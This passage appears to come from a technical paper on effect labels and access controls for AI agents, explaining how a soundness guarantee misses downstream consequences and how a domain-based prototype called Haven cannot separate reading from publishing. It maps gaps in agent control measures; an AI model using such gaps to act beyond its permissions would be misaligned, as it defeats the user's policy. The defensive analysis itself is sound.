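The soundness theorem doesn't cover this change, because a trace records only what the program itself does. Another computer updates the website, possibly after the program has finished. Similarly, the effect {send mail} is accurate whether the address belongs to one person or forwards to thousands. A service that receives a file may delete it after a second or keep it for years.

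A developer could add such consequences to the label, but they depend on settings that the service's owner can change at any time. Haven's prototype has a similar problem because it controls web access by domain name. Reading a post on a social network and publishing one can use the same domain, so the prototype can't allow reading while forbidding publishing. Adam and colleagues suggest that web services could publish contracts similar to synopses, or help to enforce the user's policy, but the host would then need a reason to trust the service.

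For some services, the host can limit the consequences through the agent's credentials. For example, it could give the assistant an access token that can't push to the branch the website is published from, but this works only if whoever creates the token knows what a push to that branch triggers.
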